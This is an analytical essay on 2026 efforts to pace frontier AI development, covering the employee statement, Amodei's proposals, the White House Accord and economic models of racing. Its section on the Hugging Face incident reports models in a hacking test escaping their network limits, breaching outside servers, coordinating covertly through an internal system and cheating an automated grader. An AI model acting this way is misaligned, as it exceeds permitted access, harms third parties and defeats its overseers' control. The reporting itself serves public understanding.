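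China's companies are closer to America's leading laboratories than their government's apparent lack of urgency would suggest. In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated their models as comparable at best to those of America's second-tier laboratories. By mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI and Z.AI had reached a level on the Artificial Analysis index that only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached before June. This suggests a gap of months in released models. It is weaker evidence of who would win an all-out race, which would also depend on the supply of chips. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's best AI chip gave a third to a half as much performance for its price as Nvidia's equivalent, and he did not know how many China could make.

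A short American lead makes his own safety plan difficult. A six-month pause, his example of what safety might require, could use up most or all of that lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers are following American ones and would slow down with them, and much larger if they are able and determined to continue alone.

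## The 2026 calls to slow down

In the second half of 2026, many of the people building frontier AI asked governments to help them slow down. More than a thousand employees of rival companies signed a joint statement in July. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan, and the heads of other companies endorsed its aim, which they called pacing. Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. By early December they had a voluntary agreement with the White House, some outside evaluators and a few short delays, but new models were still coming out every few weeks.

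### The Hugging Face incident

Calls for a slowdown predated the summer's most alarming event. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. That month, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, urged the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

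In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced and no permitted route to the internet. The models found one anyway. They also used an internal software distribution system as a message board to share what they had learned and coordinate without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

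OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intruder by then, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

The models were trying to do well on the test, but some of its problems were impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat and to get the cheating past an automated grader. The attack on Hugging Face was part of that effort. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Some gave up their own chance of success so that the others could learn from an experiment.

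Much of this detail comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group. They had too much data to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

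OpenAI also limited the investigators to a single week of events and let them into its offices for only a few days, although the agents had been breaking into other systems for about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The best independent account therefore covers only part of what happened.

Experts disagreed about what the incident meant. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to calling the models "rogue", because OpenAI had given them hacking tools and told them to get a high score. She attributed the incident to a badly designed reward rather than a loss of human control. Either way, a company that cannot predict what its models will do for a high score has reason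 to study them longer before it builds stronger ones.

### What the employees asked for

The employees released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

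The statement does not call for a pause, or for anyone to slow down yet. It does not specify the tools, which might include a way for outsiders to check how much computing power a company uses for automated research, or an agreed procedure for deciding when to slow down and when to speed up again.

Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this modest request made the letter easier to sign, because people could support it without agreeing that the danger was close. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed but said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes real disagreement in the signatories' personal comments.

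In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, separate three claims in the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that preparing to slow down is a good response. They accept that the first two are uncertain but still favour preparing, through policies that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

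The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, soon reached 1,171 and later passed 1,300. Among the signatories were Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. An early count compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
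| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares understate support among the people who build the models, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, while the totals count all employees. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

The statement had some support from management. Anthropic supported it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was cautious in its official endorsement, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling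 for a slowdown* (2026).

### Unable to stop, or unwilling?

Dozens of signatories explained their reasons in public comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". He wrote that slowing down would give people badly needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google measuring what AI models can do, called the recent pace a shock. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, worried that competition between countries would leave ever smaller margins for error.

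Gao's word "willing" is more accurate than the usual claim that companies cannot stop. A researcher at OpenAI has no power to slow OpenAI down, but several signatories run companies or their research departments and could slow at least their own. None of them can slow the others alone. If one company stops, its rivals still create the shared hazard, and it gives up its income and its influence over what happens next. Those losses are a serious reason not to stop, but they don't make stopping impossible, and a different executive might weigh them differently.

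The comments are good evidence that fear of the race is common among the scientists in it. They are weaker evidence about what most employees want, since people who were happy with the pace, or enjoying the discoveries too much to slow down, had no reason to comment. Signing a statement that one's employer supported also carried little risk. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir posted online (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), so some evidently saw a risk in being named.

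Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry, two months before he would have received his shares. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety and had moved to safety research a week before he quit.

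Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human level without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Newsit's *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic* (2026). He also rejected the argument that a company should keep accelerating because its competitors will. He suggested the world might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). This suggestion went well beyond the statement he had signed six weeks earlier.

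Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures are personal judgments that nobody can check, but they show how much danger some employees believe they are working with.

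Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about what staying would achieve, so Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Someone who thinks the work will continue regardless may see more good in doing it carefully than in leaving. Coxon thought this reasoning kept everyone racing. The project went on without him, as the one at Los Alamos did after Joseph Rotblat left.

The priority motive was also visible on the day Coxon resigned, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians, one of them an Anthropic employee, had been close to a solution and had consulted ChatGPT about it, which led to suspicions that OpenAI had used their work. OpenAI said it had not knowingly done so but could not rule out that what they typed had helped improve the model, according to RMF24's *„Igrają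 z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Two days before the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and others had had milder incidents, so he thought every developer should act as though this one had happened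 to it.

He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
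3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators make the later steps more believable, although they do not slow anything down by themselves. A company that promises to delay a model has to trust that its rivals are delaying too, and an evaluator inside a rival's offices can confirm it. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

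In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause, and Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers was, he writes, like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

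This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out other uses of time. The signatories complained in July 2026 that the world had no tools for slowing down together. Governments and companies could have started developing them in 2023, because they didn't need a dangerous model to practise inspections. Waiting until models are powerful enough to be worth studying is also risky, because by then the companies have large businesses to protect and are under more pressure to continue.

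Amodei still rejects a full pause. In his November essay, he calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and the world would lose its benefits.

### Agreement from rivals, and resistance

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and that it had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not commit him to any policy. Demis Hassabis, by then the chair of Google DeepMind, also supported slowing down, and his plan for a standards body already included a way to coordinate a slowdown.

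Each company could take the first step without the others' consent. The second is legally harder because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they sell, and a promise by three leading developers to release models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

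At the White House on 29 September, President Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A president who believes this has little reason to help American companies slow down unless he is convinced that the danger comes from the technology as well as from China.

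China called the talk of pacing a "Cold War" tactic. Amodei's plan gave it some grounds for suspicion, because he wants both talks with China and tighter limits on the chips it can buy. Coxon was pessimistic about restraining the rivalry between the two countries. But in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei praised.

Other critics suspected the companies of wanting a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that the leading developers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had given no thought to restraining the officials who would enforce those rules. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", according to Freedom Bunker. He has a point about incentives, since a slowdown that applies to everyone tends to keep the leaders ahead. That is a reason for people outside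 the industry to set the terms, though it does not make the danger less real.

Some people also saw the warnings as marketing, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic had already filed confidentially to go public and had made responsible development a large part of its appeal to investors. Coxon's case counts against this explanation. He insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and said that senior people sounded more frightened in private than in public. By leaving early, he also gave up shares in the company whose value such marketing would have raised.

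Pacing also had opponents who thought it was too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Other members of Congress proposed a law to create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

### The White House Accord

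The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and six technology leaders signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) The six were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

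The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- They will monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems by accident.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the safeguards.
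- An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and receive the reports.

They also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and accepted that the commitments might later become law. On 3 December the White House gave them deadlines. They must have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported.

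Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it also does not say who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

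Each layer responds fairly directly to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's monitoring failed, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord therefore helps with Amodei's first step, and possibly with the second if the regular meetings lead to shared standards. The July signatories had asked for a way to control the pace, and the accord gave them little of that.

### A speed limit

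On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require pacing by law. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Independent testers would examine the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block unsafe models. Mowshowitz reports that complying would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

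The most novel part is a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from getting out of control. He says AI cannot yet build its successor without people, but Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems.

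This example, which is not his, shows how the limit would work. Suppose a developer takes 128 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next.

| Waiting period | Fifth model ready after | Time between fourth and fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 248 days | 8 days |
| 14 days | 304 days | 22 days |
| 60 days | 488 days | 68 days |
| 90 days | 608 days | 98 days |

A fixed wait makes little difference while models take many months to build, but it becomes the main limit on how quickly new models arrive once they take weeks. Without it, the time between models in this example shrinks towards zero, leaving people no time to study one before the next arrives. The real delay would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model while they waited.

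Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, much shorter than the one it wants the law to require of everyone. One would expect this of a company that fears losing its place. The same fear applies between countries. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not wait as well. Amodei answers that export controls can slow China, and that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

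By the end of November, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic. Amodei said he would extend the six-week delay to its next model if he was not satisfied with progress on security and alignment by January. OpenAI had slowed some of its research after the Hugging Face incident. Common Dreams judged Amodei's proposal more detailed and more explicit about limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

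Product releases showed little sign of slowing. Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new leading models in November. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei most wanted to restrain.

But release dates are a poor measure of restraint, because companies had started work on many of these models before the September appeals. The effect of Anthropic's delay will appear only in 2027. Until then, its rivals have six extra weeks to catch up, and the accord does not require them to wait.

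## Models of whether rivals can slow down together

Companies that compete for profit may still hold back if each fears a disaster that would ruin them all. Several economists have tried to work out when companies would do this without a law forcing them to. Some find that restraint can be in everyone's interest, while others find that rivals will race however terrible the disaster would be. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how rivals respond when one company slows down.

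### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh finished less than two weeks after Amodei's September appeal, models two companies that care only about profit. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1, as researchers learn to control AI and institutions prepare for it. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk at any moment depends on how far above the threshold the company is.

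Racing at full speed makes a company's own profits grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at a smaller rate, β, so both earn more when they advance together. Both companies discount future profits at rate r.

The simplest case has a constant hazard, h, anywhere above the threshold. If both companies race, each unit of current profit is worth 1/(r + h − (α − β)). If they start level at the threshold and then rise with it, their profits grow more slowly but they face no danger, and the same unit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth more when

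h > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both companies give up by pacing. If the hazard is lower than this, they cannot sustain pacing, because either can earn at least the racing payoff by breaking away.

A higher hazard makes pacing possible, but racing may remain stable too. Suppose a company has a small lead and expects its rival to race whatever it does. It can stay at the threshold, safe from disaster, until the rival catches up. This costs it (1 − g)α in growth, so it is worthwhile only if

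h > (1 − g)α.

For illustration, let α be 60% a year, β 40% and g one half.

| Hazard above the threshold | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing |
| 10% to 30% a year | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 30% a year | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how little a company may lose by slowing down first. A leader at the threshold gets 0.345 per unit of current profit by racing at once. If it waits for its rival to catch up and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.340. By their formulas, it gets about 0.370 if the rival paces with it instead. Waiting therefore lowers its payoff by 1.5% if the rival keeps racing and raises it by 7% if the rival paces, so the leader should wait if it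 thinks the chance that the rival will pace is better than about one in six.

The leader has to give up its lead, however, because the follower in this arrangement races until it catches up. Roussel and colleagues, who model two states, also find a difference between the two positions, since the leader can pause from a position of strength while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. If capability is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that the leader prefers to race forever. A slowdown is therefore easier to sustain before capability gets far ahead of safety.

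Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also let each company see its rival's capability only after a lag, L. A company that secretly goes from speed g to full speed builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and then keeps it. In the illustration above, with a discount rate of 30% a year, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than this:

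| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 12% a year | 6 months |
| 15% a year | 15 months |
| 20% a year | 35 months |

Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting internal progress, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives METR as an example. This supports Amodei's case for giving evaluators access. But this version of the model treats only released systems as dangerous, so it leaves out the risks of recursive self-improvement inside a company.

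### Stopping when news travels slowly

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask what makes coordination difficult.

In this earlier model, from July, a company that stops can never start again. Only pushing the technology further is dangerous, so the risk ends once both companies have stopped, but they keep earning from what they have built. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard first equals the proportional gain in profit a company could make by advancing while its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too, so they need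 no treaty.

If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. In the main numerical example, though, this takes an average delay of more than 15 years, if time is measured in years. Distrust is a much bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh model distrust by adding a chance that a rival never stops, whatever it sees. In their example, with an average delay of two years, both companies race until disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. If each thinks that chance is 50%, the probability that two willing companies race forever is at most 4%.

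The trust needed is so low because the example has a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. If the chance is 45%, the same formulas give a minimum of about 38% instead of 9%. Companies that think the danger is smaller therefore need more confidence in each other.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can also make things worse. It makes stopping first less risky, but it also means a company loses less by racing until the other has visibly stopped. When each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, they can stop together if news takes longer than about 2.3 years. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, this plan fails because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than 7 months, a company can accept the risk of stopping first.

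All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If existing systems remain dangerous after development stops, the hazard's rate of increase restrains companies, not its level. Companies that already face a severe but steady risk have less future profit to protect, so they may race further. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

### When a shared disaster drops out of the decision

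Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race already under way, making a shared disaster worse does not make anyone more cautious. His model has two players, and whoever deploys AGI first takes everything. AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. The payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

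follower: −(1 − π)D.

A player wants to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The disaster term appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, leaving the condition πV > I.

Suppose that I is 1, π is one half and D is 100. Each player will deploy as soon as AGI is worth more than 2, but a player who accounts for the possible disaster expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 102. Between these values, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as D increases.

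The disaster cancels out because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same moment with the same risk, so holding back prevents nothing. Tan says he takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas in RAND's game countries decide in advance whether to accelerate. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, too, a company's restraint can change what its rival does next, or at least keep the danger lower for a while.

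A small extension, which is not Tan's, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that if a player waits, the rival deploys with probability k, and otherwise nobody deploys and nobody loses anything. Deploying is then better only when

πV − I > (1 − k)(1 − π)D.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (k) | Value of AGI needed to make deploying worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 52 |
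| 0% | 102 |

The size of the disaster is irrelevant to the player's decision only if the player is certain that holding back would change nothing. Even a one-in-ten chance that it would change something makes the required value six times as high. The argument that AI "will happen anyway" therefore justifies ignoring the size of the disaster only if it is almost exactly true when the player decides.

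The fear that someone worse will win is even more dangerous. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, letting the rival go first adds 10 to its expected loss in this example. Deploying itself adds only 1, so a player certain that its rival will deploy would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. In the extension, this holds if the player thinks the rival is more than 85% likely to deploy. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the players most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to deploy first.

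Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster will not slow the race unless it leads to new rules, such as requiring developers to deposit money that they forfeit if they release an uncertified system. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Hugging Face incident led to calls for a slowdown and some short delays, but no obvious drop in releases.

### 18 months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster companies would go when racing than under a common rule. Its model follows three companies through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research.

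The inputs are scenario assumptions, not forecasts. Gan takes the two most important, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The common rule sets one research share for all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. That payoff excludes harm to everyone else, so a rule chosen to benefit the public might be stricter.

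Companies go faster than this rule would allow for two reasons. They compete for commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Each company also counts only the damage a catastrophe would do to its own stake, which is a third of the industry's total. Gan calls this second problem the hazard externality.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
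|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)p,

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from each month's head start, and p the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and p = one half, this comes to about 8.3%. The contest supplies 7.5 points of this, the hazard externality 0.5 and ordinary impatience 0.25. Under the common rule only impatience remains, so a racing company demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month.

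The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. The contest's share of that gap depends on which force Gan removes first, because the contest and the hazard externality strengthen each other. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, removing the contest lowers the risk by only 27 points, or 39%. The average is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the hazard externality explains more than half of the difference.

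These shares do not show that real companies race mainly for market leadership, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. Impatience and the hazard externality alone could not explain such a fast race, so the contest had to account for the rest. No contest reproduces the assumed race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%.

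The 69 months also depend on computing power doubling every six months, however slowly the companies develop AI. With that growth, an industry using 0.06% of its computing power for capability research would still finish in under six years. Investors might not keep funding chip purchases at that rate if the companies' models barely improved. Delay helps only because safety researchers learn in the meantime. If they learned nothing, the companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following the common rule. A rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would leave the risk at 47%.

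### One company's restraint, and the Accord

If one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace alone, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the fall to 57% comes from the restrained company adding less risk itself, since the chance would still fall to about 61% if its rivals did not react.

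Gan emphasises that a common rule achieves much more, but 18 percentage points is a very large reduction for one company to make. It counts against Jared Kaplan's claim that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping alone, although the model leaves out the researchers and influence a company might lose by holding back.

In the model, the risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes that the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at any given pace, so the increase comes entirely from their racing harder.

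Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it audits safety but lets each company choose its speed. The audits could still reduce the risk by making companies do more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the companies would respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share, a common rule would cut the risk to about 4%.

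This verdict treats audits only as a way to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, reliable news about a rival's internal progress can itself help companies slow down. The Accord's auditors might provide such news, but the Accord does not require them to publish their findings.

### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, open publication can also bring companies to the common rule's pace, without a speed limit. If every company immediately publishes each finding about capability, all of them work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because each company's research now brings forward everyone's rewards as well as everyone's risk. The companies slow to an average research share of 0.06%, although each still cares only about its own profit.

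A scientific norm of immediate publication might restrain companies in a way that scientific curiosity does not. Curious people who run a company may not mind losing, but they still face rivals who do. Immediate publication would restrain even companies that badly want to win, because no discovery could give them a lead.

Ordinary scientific publishing would not be enough to stop researchers from racing. Structural biologists publish their results but still race for credit, because they keep their work secret until it is ready. The companies in Gan's model want a commercial prize, and immediate publication would prevent any of them from winning it by being faster. Researchers could still compete to publish first, however. To remove most of that incentive, they would have to share unfinished work or share the credit.

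The result seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, a finding Emery-Xu and colleagues later qualified. But the teams in Armstrong's model learn how strong a rival is without getting its discoveries. If a team just behind had the leader's methods, it would have no gap to close and so no reason to take extra risks. The teams also choose a safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or respond when it speeds up. AI companies today publish test scores but keep many of their methods secret, so rivals learn how far behind they are without getting help to catch up.

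In practice, openness would also fall short of Gan's ideal. By the model's figures, a company that published three months late would have about 25% better odds against each rival, so some of the competition would return. Each company would also gain by reading its rivals' findings while hiding its own best ones. Companies would therefore need a binding rule and a way to detect secret research, just as they would for a speed limit.

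A more basic objection is that Gan's model covers only catastrophes from losing control of AI and leaves out the harm people might do on purpose with published methods. A finding that lets three American companies keep level with each other could also help a criminal group or a hostile government, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published. Gan acknowledges that findings would reach foreign rivals but leaves this out of the calculations. Sharing findings only among American companies would require keeping foreign spies out of all of them.

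*The IAEA Solution* models a narrower exchange, in which a leader shares some technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it can prevent a race depends on how far behind the laggard is.
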